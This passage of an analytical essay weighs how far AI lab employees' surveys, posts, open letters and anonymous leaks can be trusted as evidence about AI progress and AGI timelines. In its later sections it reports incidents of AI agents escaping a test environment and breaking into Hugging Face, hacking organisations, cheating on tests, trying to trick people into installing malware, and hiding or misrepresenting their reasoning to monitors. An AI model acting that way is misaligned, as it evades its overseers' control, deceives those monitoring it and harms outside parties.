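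In their first answers, nearly a third of the respondents disagreed with the rest on a question where "no" was the more convenient answer for their employer, which doesn't look much like groupthink. The staff became unanimous, or nearly so, only after the follow-ups. The first answers, which Anthropic published, are therefore better evidence of how independently its staff think.

Contacting only the people who answered yes can distort the result even if nobody is pressured. Suppose all five yes answers were mistakes, so that about 30% of the people who doubted the model first answered yes. If believers made the opposite mistake equally often, each had a 30% chance of being among the eleven who answered no and were never contacted. The company could easily have missed one believer this way, but the chance of missing two out of two is only about 10%. Selective follow-up alone therefore probably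 didn't hide many yes answers. If the result was badly wrong, it was more likely because the conversations changed what people were willing to say.

Any pressure here pushed towards a lower estimate of AI's abilities, because a yes would have made the release harder to justify. Anthropic reduced that pressure by deciding to publish the extra risk analysis anyway. This is the opposite of the bias that critics usually suspect in insiders. But an employee with shares in the company also gains if the next model comes out on time, so the same financial interest could lead her to exaggerate AI progress on a podcast and understate it in a safety survey. Anyone correcting for her incentives has to know which answer would have suited her on that occasion.

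The episode also shows that expert answers can be unstable. The respondents were technical staff answering a written question about their own field, yet by Anthropic's account five of the sixteen either misread the threshold or changed their minds. Employees who tell a journalist that AGI is three years away may have no written definition to work from, and the journalist may not ask again. If twenty insiders give the same date, some of them are probably forecasting different things.

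METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR relied on its own tests and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a scientific field. By Goldman's test, this agreement counts as further evidence, since METR looked for flaws, found several, and reached the same conclusion from different evidence. METR's judgment was not fully independent, however, because the terms of the review allowed Anthropic to veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing.

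### The Mythos Preview survey

Two months later Anthropic asked similar questions about a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), one of eighteen respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. The company didn't talk to the respondents about their answers, but suspected that doing so would lower these numbers, as it had the previous time.

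Anthropic discounted five answers because five other answers, about a weaker model, had not held up. That is a reasonable guess, but making a habit of it would be dangerous. When a model does reach the threshold, probably only a minority of employees will notice at first, and their answers will look the same as the five that Anthropic discounted.

The two surveys also can't show whether opinion at the company changed. About 31% of respondents gave one of the more optimistic answers in February and 28% in April, although Anthropic describes the new model as a striking leap. With eighteen people chosen at random, the true share among all technical staff could be from about one in eight to one in two. The range would be wider if the respondents had influenced each other.

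Survey results also depend on who takes part. Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on the employees who used its models most. For Opus 4.6, it deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles, who gave lower estimates of how much the model helped them. Heavy users may understand a model best, but their work may also be unusually easy to automate. If they are also the employees most eager to talk about AI in public, outsiders will hear a more optimistic view than most staff hold.

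For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer rather than on either survey answer. This official, who is in charge of applying the company's safety policy, had talked to employees and watched how they worked. The public therefore learned of a large staff's experience largely through one person's summary, and Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for the officer's judgement.

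### Internal claims that shrank

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. In the first weeks, several people claimed it had independently made a major research contribution. The company looked into each claim and found the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a human had specified. In others, it was unclear from the project's full history who deserved the credit.

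Anthropic acknowledged a selection effect, because it checked only claims that the model had done something impressive, and nobody looked as hard for contributions that people had overlooked. Still, insiders are worth listening to because they have private evidence like these early stories, and in this case the stories were exaggerated before anyone checked them. Ten employees who moved their AGI dates earlier after hearing one of the stories would all have made the same mistake.

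Employees can also draw the same wrong conclusion from their own work. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall AI progress by less than a factor of two, partly because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It thought doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. An engineer who feels four times as productive may assume the whole field is moving four times as fast, and colleagues who feel similarly productive may assume so too without talking to her.

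### How answers differ between employers

People may misjudge even their own productivity. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and managers. They said that AI let them work three times as fast, at the median, and had raised the value of their work by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, depending on how METR phrased the question. But in an experiment in early 2025, METR found that developers overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. If the survey's respondents made a similar error, averaging their answers would not remove it.

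METR examined the seven people who gave the highest estimates, of tenfold gains or more. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others and had too little information to judge another two. The seventh seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. As at Anthropic, the most striking claims mostly looked weaker after examination.

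METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group in the survey. METR tentatively attributes this to staff knowing about the earlier experiment and correcting for it. They may also have corrected too much, or done work that AI helps with less. If the first explanation is right, the colleagues' shared knowledge reduced a bias that most other respondents still had, and the correlation between them would have made them more accurate.

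Jurkovic polled METR employees while he was an intern there and reported that more than half had a median AGI date before the end of 2030. He defined AGI as the ability to automate 95% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023. His best guess for the share was about 80%, though he warned that his method wasn't very robust.

METR's staff expect AGI by 2030 but also give the lowest estimates of how much AI helps them today, so general enthusiasm about AI is a poor explanation for their forecasts. That makes the forecasts somewhat more persuasive. But METR's staff also share an employer and the same test results, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to apply for a job there. METR is also not fully independent of the labs, since it tests their models and lab employees can read its results.

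No independent organisation seems to have published a survey of when the staff of a single frontier lab expect AGI. METR would like AI companies to run productivity surveys with larger samples and more careful questions. It also recommends asking managers and people who study productivity how much more value employees are producing, because their answers may be less biased than the employees' own. A company could easily add a question about when its employees expect AGI to such a survey, but it might not want to publish the answers.

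### Company staff among other experts

The closest substitute for single-lab data covers many companies. From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They invited randomly chosen research and engineering staff from companies that develop or apply frontier models, and their final sample included 27 of them. For most results, they grouped these 27 with 25 policy researchers as "AI experts."

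Participants divided their probability among three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The table shows the range of probabilities given by the middle half of each group.

| Group | People | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 17–60% | 7–20% |
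| AI experts | 52 | 17–60% | 5–20% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 30–66% | 5–15% |
| Public | 401 | 20–60% | 5–25% |

The AI experts' forecasts varied about as much as the economists' and covered nearly the same range. About thirteen of the 52 AI experts gave rapid progress a probability above 20%. Even if all thirteen worked at AI companies, the other fourteen company employees gave it 20% or less. So the company employees were not all repeating a confident forecast of rapid progress.

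They could still have expected AGI soon, because the rapid scenario requires capable robots, which many definitions of AGI leave out, and requires AI to do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do. An employee could expect AI to automate office work by 2028 and still give this scenario a low probability. As with the stock analysts' forecasts, widely spread answers can still share a large error.

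The sample may also differ from the insiders the public hears from. Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. Those who did may be unusually patient or interested in forecasting. But the survey probably reached employees who would never sign an open letter or appear on a podcast. Dario Amodei has said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, while the AI experts' median forecast for unemployment in 2050 was 8%, even assuming rapid progress. Karger and colleagues note that their sample may not include the people in the industry with the most extreme views.

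### Outsiders who are wrong together

Someone who distrusts insiders could consult a large, varied panel instead. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median predictions for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

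On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median prediction, and it was 18 minutes below the experts' median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'. More than seven months remained in which a better model could appear, so all three predictions were almost certainly too low.

The groups differ greatly in expertise, but they started from the same number. The time horizon has to double about every seven months to get from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 or 3.5 by the end of December. METR had reported a doubling time of about seven months in 2025, so many panelists may have extended a published trend. If so, the agreement between experts and superforecasters shows mainly that both groups relied on the same trend.

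This case also shows how valuable a single insider can be. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for about ten weeks before METR published its result. When the survey opened in April, one of them could probably have told the panel that a forecast of three or four hours for the end of the year was too low, and would have been more useful than another hundred panelists. A second Anthropic employee would have added little, because they would have based the same correction on the same model.

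The panel's experts and superforecasters also gave similar AGI dates. Both groups see an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Their error about one benchmark shows that both groups can miss in the same direction, so their agreement on AGI is weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be. The error doesn't show that their AGI dates are too late. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, both groups also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, presumably in response to much of the same news.

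A larger set of forecasts lets researchers look for shared errors across several questions. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest advertised a forecasting survey about the coming year to its followers, and 421 people answered. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later helped score the forecasts. Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the right answer.

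| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
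| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

These forecasters were more optimistic about AI than most people, but their medians were too low on five of six questions about AI abilities and revenue. Two of those misses were tiny, but the forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. A group that expects AGI soon therefore doesn't always overestimate progress over the next year.

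The last column suggests that their errors were correlated. On average, the ranges contained the outcome 77% of the time, close to the intended 80%. But the misses were concentrated on a few questions. On revenue, 47 of 111 ranges missed. If the errors had been independent, about 22 would have missed, and as many as 47 misses would almost never occur.

This pattern gives a rough idea of the correlation. If everyone's ranges were well calibrated and their errors had a correlation of 0.3, about 87% of the ranges would contain the outcome on a question with no shared error. About 59% would on a question with an unusually large shared error of two standard deviations. The best and worst results in the table are very close to those figures. Seven questions are far too few to establish the correlation, but if it were 0.3, the 421 people would be worth only about 3.3 independent forecasters.

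Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate about the next twelve months of progress on the five benchmarks, but chance could easily explain the difference. Some people with late dates expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast but think high scores are weaker evidence of how close AI is to replacing human workers. An excellent record of forecasting benchmarks a year ahead would therefore show that a lab employee understands her models well, but a listener would still need a separate reason to trust her date for AGI.

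## Hints, open letters and anonymous sources

Few people read staff surveys. Most hear about insiders' views from social media posts, petitions and news stories with unnamed sources, which leave out employees who chose to say nothing. A rumour that OpenAI had secretly built AGI spread this way in the winter of 2024–25, and enough of the posts survive to trace the rumour from person to person.

### How a rumour of AGI grew

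In December 2024, a few days after OpenAI released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model, an employee named Vahid Kazemi wrote on X that in his opinion "we have already achieved AGI". Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"* that Kazemi meant AI that was "better than most humans at most tasks", not better than any human at any task. The public could already try o1, and his claim relied on a definition of AGI that is easy to meet rather than on inside information.

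Later that month OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model, and its staff began to sound more excited. VentureBeat (2025) collected some of their posts. On 3 January the safety researcher Stephen McAleer wrote that he missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". Two days later Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", and Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, warned that the world wasn't taking the consequences of AI seriously enough. Altman had also posted "near the singularity; unclear which side". According to The Rundown AI's *Sam Altman's singularity speculation*, he later said this could refer to whether we live in a simulation, or to how hard it is to tell when AI has taken off.

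Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer whom many AI researchers read, then tried to explain the mood in a comment that Willison (2025) quoted on 16 January. Branwen argued that the main purpose of a model like o1 was to produce training data for its successors. He suggested that staff who had watched the scores climb from one model to the next might feel that OpenAI had "broken out" and that its models would soon take over AI research. The comment fuelled rumours that the company had already succeeded (Nolan, 2025). Branwen later added that he didn't think OpenAI had achieved AGI or was about to.

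Meanwhile, several anonymous accounts on X hinted that they belonged to OpenAI insiders and wrote that a new model had frightened the company's researchers. On 17 January, Noam Brown, a leading reasoning researcher at OpenAI, complained of "lots of vague AI hype" and said that many research problems remained unsolved. The Decoder noted in *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025) that his comments directly challenged McAleer's post.

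The rumour continued after Brown's complaint. That Sunday Axios reported that a top company, possibly OpenAI, would announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents" within weeks, and that Altman would give government officials a closed-door briefing on 30 January. It also said that several OpenAI staff had been telling friends they were "both jazzed and spooked" by recent progress. On Monday Altman wrote that the hype was out of control, that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it next month, and that people should cut their expectations "100x".

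### Who relied on whom

| Who | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kazemi | December | o1, which the public already had |
| McAleer, Altman, Achiam | 3–5 January | Work inside OpenAI, with few details |
| Branwen | By 16 January | The staff's mood, and his own reading of published results |
| Anonymous accounts | Mid-January | Unproven claims to be insiders, later mixed with details from the news |
| Axios | 19 January | Unnamed sources in government and AI companies |

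By 19 January a reader could have counted about ten sources: four OpenAI staff (including Altman), Branwen, at least three anonymous accounts, and Axios's own sources in two kinds of organisation. Most of their claims were probably based on one development, the improvement from o1 to o3, and OpenAI had announced much of that in December.

Branwen contributed a technical argument about training data, which readers could assess without knowing how anyone at OpenAI felt. But his remark about the staff's mood spread instead, and that was a guess based on posts readers could have seen for themselves. He later said Noam Brown was one of the people he had in mind, but Brown was asking everybody to calm down.

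According to Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the Alignment Forum, the anonymous accounts at first said only that some kind of innovation was coming. After a news story described GPT-4b micro, an OpenAI biology model that redesigns proteins, they began to say that the breakthrough concerned health and longevity. As far as Ruthenis could tell, the leakers had added these details after reading the story, but a newcomer would have thought that the leaks and the news confirmed each other. Ruthenis also found that people changed Branwen's comment as they passed it on. Branwen had suggested that staff might feel close to superintelligence, and people repeated this as a claim that OpenAI was close to it.

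Ruthenis found no employee other than Brown who had joined in under a real name. That seems right for the specific claims of mid-January but not for the whole month, since McAleer, Achiam and Altman had posted under their own names. Ruthenis suspected that OpenAI had orchestrated the affair, but he had no direct evidence of a campaign and allowed that the accounts might belong to trolls. Tangermann, in *Rumors Swirl That OpenAI Is About to Reveal a "PhD-Level" Human-Tier Intelligence*, pointed out that OpenAI had announced a partnership with Axios only the week before. This is a reason for caution about the report but doesn't show that anybody planted it.

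Even the report of Altman's briefing may have had fewer sources than it seemed. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO to brief US officials on advanced AI agents* (2025), the newsletter Transformer had reportedly described the same meeting a week earlier. Anyone who read both reports would have needed to know whether the two outlets had different sources.

### Hints compared with what followed

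OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, four days after the Axios report, and a research agent called deep research ten days after that. It also released o3-mini. Mowshowitz's *AI #100* (2025) reported that Altman called o3-mini worse than the existing o1-pro at most things but much faster. Agents did arrive within weeks, as Axios's sources had promised, but they weren't the "true replacement for human workers" that Axios had said such a breakthrough could lead to.

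A similar rumour had spread a year earlier. In November 2023, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* cited two people who said staff had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. In a passage quoted by OODA Loop, one source said the discovery, called Q*, could solve grade-school maths problems, but Reuters couldn't verify this. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* reported that a source had told The Verge the board never received such a letter. Later reporting linked Q* to the work that became o1, so the researchers had noticed something important about ten months before the public could use it, though o1 did not threaten humanity.

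Employees have also made claims precise enough to check. In July 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for its own model, whose answers the olympiad's graders had marked. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. The site called a problem open if Bloom didn't know of a solution.

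| Hint or claim | What followed | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Q*, a threat to humanity (November 2023) | o1, ten months later | Real advance, alarm overstated |
| Super-agents within weeks (January 2025) | Operator and deep research | On time, much overstated |
| Olympiad gold (July 2025) | A rival reached the same score | Correct |
| Ten Erdős problems solved (October 2025) | The solutions were already in print | Wrong within a day |
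| Claude Mythos Preview's major research contributions (early 2026) | Anthropic checked each claim | Real but smaller |
| Unreleased models far ahead of public ones (November 2026) | One had already helped prove the Riemann hypothesis | Correct about ability |

The Erdős claim was wrong, but it would not have misled anyone for long about where AI was heading. By November 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had helped generate solutions to hundreds of mathematics problems. Anyone who had started ignoring OpenAI's staff on mathematics after the October embarrassment would have missed this.

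All six hints concerned something real, and four of them exaggerated it. But six cases selected this way can't show that a listener should believe insiders about the direction of progress and discount their claims about its size. People still talk about these cases because a famous model followed or somebody famous had to back down, and nobody keeps a list of the excited posts that led to nothing. The anonymous accounts of January 2025 also promised superintelligence within weeks, and if they count as insiders, the record looks much worse.

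Suppose employees of the labs post 200 hints over two years, and 20 of them happen to precede a release that seems to match. If commentators remember all 20 but only five of the other 180, insiders will seem to have been right 80% of the time instead of 10%. Vague hints make this worse, because they are easy to match to a release afterward. A hint about a model that the company never releases may never be scored.

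In a fair test, researchers would start with a fixed list of employees and save everything they post. Readers who didn't know what happened next would write down what each post predicted, and by when. Most of the posts from January 2025 would probably be too vague for this, since it is hard to say what "near the singularity" predicts.

### When a post costs its author something

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative, but becomes less so as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge. An OpenAI employee who owns shares and enjoys having an audience has reasons to sound excited regardless of what she has seen.

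The strength of an employee's hint as evidence depends on how often she would have posted it anyway. Suppose she posts an excited hint in 60% of the months when her lab has made a breakthrough and in 50% of the months when it hasn't. Her post should multiply a reader's odds of a breakthrough by only 1.2. If ten colleagues had the same habits and decided separately whether to post, ten hints together would multiply the odds by about six. If nine of them posted because the first one's post was popular, the figure would still be about 1.2. A single hint from a quieter colleague, who posts in 30% of breakthrough months and 3% of other months, would multiply the odds by ten.

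A post is stronger evidence when its author can lose something by it. Weil named ten problems, so Bloom could show that he was wrong, and Weil was embarrassed. The olympiad claim carried the same risk, which made it worth taking seriously on the day it appeared, before Google DeepMind's result. Altman has taken no such risk with the singularity. Riemer and Peter (2026) report in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that he said in July 2026 that we are now "in the singularity". A year and a half earlier, he had wondered which side of it we were on. No event in between could have shown either remark to be false.

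A statement is also more credible when it goes against the interests of the speaker's employer. Brown's post deserved attention because he was a researcher at a company that benefits from excitement, and he was trying to reduce it. This argument is weaker for Altman's "100x". He was about to release a model that he considered worse than o1-pro at most things, and a chief executive in that position wants people to expect less. His statement that OpenAI had not built AGI is better evidence, because investors and business partners could have held him to it if it were untrue.

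An employee who anonymously leaks details of a secret training run could lose her job, which makes her warning more credible than a cheerful post under her own name. But someone pretending to be an employee risks nothing, and readers on X can't tell the two apart. A journalist can at least check where a source works, so an unnamed source in a newspaper can be stronger evidence than an unnamed account. Readers then depend on the journalist to say how many separate sources there are and how those sources know what they claim.

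### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. An archived copy from that evening lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The table shows the four largest groups of signatories. Its third column uses LinkedIn headcounts and a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The last column shows how many independent forecasts each group would be worth if all its members had made forecasts, assuming an error correlation of 0.4.

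| Employer | Signatories | Share of staff | Worth alone, if these were forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | 2.5 |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | 2.5 |
| Meta | 62 | not given | 2.4 |

If errors also had a correlation of 0.2 between companies, all 1,116 people in the table would be worth about 3.7 independent forecasts under the formula for several labs. Four people, one from each company, would be worth 2.5, the same as Anthropic's 533. These correlations are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Correlations of 0.8 within companies and 0.6 between them, which are closer to what economists' growth forecasts show, would lower the total for all 1,116 people to 1.5. Correlations of 0.1 and 0.05 would raise it to about 15.

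The signatories made no forecast. The closest thing to one is the claim in the statement that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and an employee can agree that her company believes this without believing it herself. The next sentence mentions a "real risk" that AI will outrun human control, which someone could honestly sign whether they put that risk at 5% or 90%. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the statement, admires this ambiguity and thinks it is deliberate. He thinks the statement contains about as much as anyone could write without losing signatures.

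The personal comments show how much disagreement the wording allowed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, fears every path he can see that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown soon.

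Only 70 signatories in the archived copy left a comment, and very few of the comments mention a date. Michael Tontchev of Meta expects superhuman AI within three to ten years. Two other comments report other people's opinions. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI writes that many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years, and Dawn Song of Meta writes that many researchers think AI could start improving itself within a few years. Adding Wolfe and Song to a list of insiders with short timelines might count the same opinions twice, since the experts and researchers they cite may already be on it.

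Other comments contain evidence that a signature can't convey. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, reports that the models do more of his team's work every month and have significantly increased its rate of progress, and that he isn't sure where this will stop. His colleague Alex Cloud no longer writes code. Geoff Penington of OpenAI says he used to wish big training improvements were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder. Joseph and Cloud are describing the same company's models, so their comments provide less evidence than two independent reports would, but Penington was working with another company's models.

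Several signatories were also responding to one recent event. A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Walker Smith of Meta called the break-in an undeniable warning sign. Nolan (2026) wrote in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the incident seemed to have caused alarm throughout the industry. To the extent that the break-in persuaded people to sign, their signatures reflect a single piece of evidence, which people outside the labs could also read about.

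### What it cost to sign

Most employees of Anthropic and OpenAI risked little by signing, because they were publicly agreeing with their companies' leaders. The site lists senior people first, among them Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the statement within about a day. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

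Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, so some of them evidently still saw a risk. They could have been worried about a manager's opinion or future job applications, or they could have disliked attention. Anonymity also removes most of the credit a signatory might hope to earn, so an anonymous signature may be a better guide than a named one to what a person thinks.

The difference between companies suggests that the workplace mattered. Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's, which would be surprising if employees had all decided separately from the same public evidence. People who worry about AI may prefer to work at Anthropic, Amodei's signature may have encouraged others, and the organisers may have had more friends there. The staff figures are rough, and the Google figure is especially doubtful because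 Trask divided all Google signatories by a headcount that appears to cover mainly DeepMind.

About 96% of staff at the three companies hadn't signed by that evening. Some had presumably never heard of the statement, and others may have thought it too weak or too strong, or wanted to stay out of politics. Nobody knows how many refused. All signatures also count equally, so a recruiter or an account executive adds as much to the total as the chief scientist of OpenAI.

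The headcount is the right number for judging how many people might cooperate with a slowdown. Correlation between the signers doesn't matter for this purpose, because each signature is one more person who might cooperate. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people at all the labs could see that the others also wanted to slow down. A company trying to judge whether its own staff or a rival's would accept a slowdown has good reason to care whether ten people signed or a thousand. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used the statement in roughly this way when he raised his estimate of the chance that the world will handle AI sensibly. Mowshowitz also became more hopeful.

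### How journalists and politicians used the number

The number of signatures spread more widely than the letter's text. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) put the number in its headline, and by 2 August *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported 1,324. In the illustration above, the extra 190 people would add almost nothing to the evidence about when AGI will arrive. They could also see the leaders' names and both companies' endorsements before they signed, so they had more reason than the first thousand to sign because others had.

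Some outlets misreported the request. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story on the website of the local station ABC11, reported that employees were urging the government to slow AI development. They had asked for the means to slow it later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. In Nolan's article, Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, took the number of signatories from rival companies as a sign of "strong consensus". The signatories did agree on the request, but a reader could easily take him to mean that they agreed about the danger or its date.

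Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress from New Jersey, used the count more carefully, as evidence of support for a policy, which is what the signatures show. On 4 August he announced his support for the statement "signed by more than 1,300 employees", and described serious warnings "from the people building them" (Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). He also argued separately that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations.

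A month later, five state legislators made a similar case without citing how many lab employees agreed. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), by Alex Bores of New York and four colleagues from New York, Illinois and California, called on the labs to negotiate a framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify. It relied on reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. If these incidents happened, the argument is equally strong however many employees reported them or signed a letter about them.

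### Two dozen sources in November

Employees sign open letters publicly, and the letters are mostly vague, but employees can talk to reporters anonymously and in detail. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that these models were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

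Her sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others doubted it and wanted the companies to stop training new models. This disagreement makes it less likely that she had found one circle of like-minded friends, or that somebody had briefed all of them. It doesn't show how common each view is inside the companies, because a careful reporter looks for people on both sides.

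The value of two dozen sources depends on the claim. They are overwhelming evidence that staff are arguing about whether to release or train new models, because so many people are very unlikely to have coordinated to invent the same argument. They count for much less than two dozen independent opinions on whether anyone can control the models, because most of them have presumably seen the same few models and test results. If twelve worked at each company, the correlations used for *Pacing the Frontier* would make all 24 together worth about three independent judgments. The two companies have different models, so reports of similar trouble at both are more persuasive than twice as many complaints from one.

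Sources also can't establish how many employees agree with them. The two companies had about 16,000 staff between them by the LinkedIn counts, so even if every source worked there, Mills had heard from only one or two employees in every thousand. Employees who feel their managers aren't listening are the most likely to call a reporter. Several sources told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

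In one of the story's on-the-record statements, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, but he was quoting an essay by Amodei, his chief executive. Whether they count as two worried leaders depends partly on whether he would have posted the sentence even if he thought Amodei was wrong. He studies alignment for a living, so he probably has enough evidence of his own for his agreement to add something.

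It is unclear whether the sources' financial interests favored making these claims. Anthropic's shares had just begun trading, and a report that its best models might never go on sale is bad for revenue, though describing them as frighteningly powerful is flattering. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI denied there was a problem. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might hold back even at a cost. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

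The claim about the models' abilities had public support that no source could have faked. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Anyone who could follow the proof no longer had to trust an insider that such models existed. There is no comparable public evidence yet that the models can't be controlled, apart from incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

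### Employees who leave

Most of the people quoted so far still had jobs to protect when they spoke. Steven Adler had already left OpenAI after four years when he announced his departure in January 2025, a week after Altman's "100x" post. According to Fortune (2025), he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that no lab had a solution to alignment. Jacob Coxon was one of the 533 Anthropic employees on the July list and left the company in protest in September 2026.

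Leaving a lab makes it harder to dismiss what someone says as marketing. It also frees them from the daily strain of disagreeing with colleagues, although a contract may still limit what they can say. Coxon's resignation makes it much more likely that he means what he says. But a listener who already thought he was sincere in July should hardly change their view of AI, because leaving gave Coxon no new evidence about it. His signature, his resignation and any later interviews all come from the same person and largely from the same few months of work.

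His case is also a poor test of whether his job had kept him from speaking freely. The July text asked for tools, and in September he accused companies of recklessness, but the July text had to suit more than a thousand people, so he may have held the stronger view all along. His predicted dates for AGI from before and after he resigned would have been far more useful, because a sudden shift between them would suggest reputational herding.

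Departing employees also acquire new incentives. A dramatic exit brings attention, and perhaps a book or a job at an organisation that shares the leaver's fears. Someone who joins a competitor exchanges one set of shares and colleagues for another. McAleer, whose post about superintelligence helped to start the rumours of January 2025, had moved to Anthropic by the time he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Achiam, still at OpenAI, signed too. Counting either man's signature separately from his posts would count one insider twice.

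A former employee's inside knowledge also goes out of date. If lab access gives about two and a half months of foresight, as Redwood Research estimates, Coxon's private knowledge of Anthropic's models had lost most of its value by December. A former employee who still warns of a secret breakthrough a year after leaving is relying on friends who stayed, so the warning is not independent evidence for anyone who has already heard from those friends.

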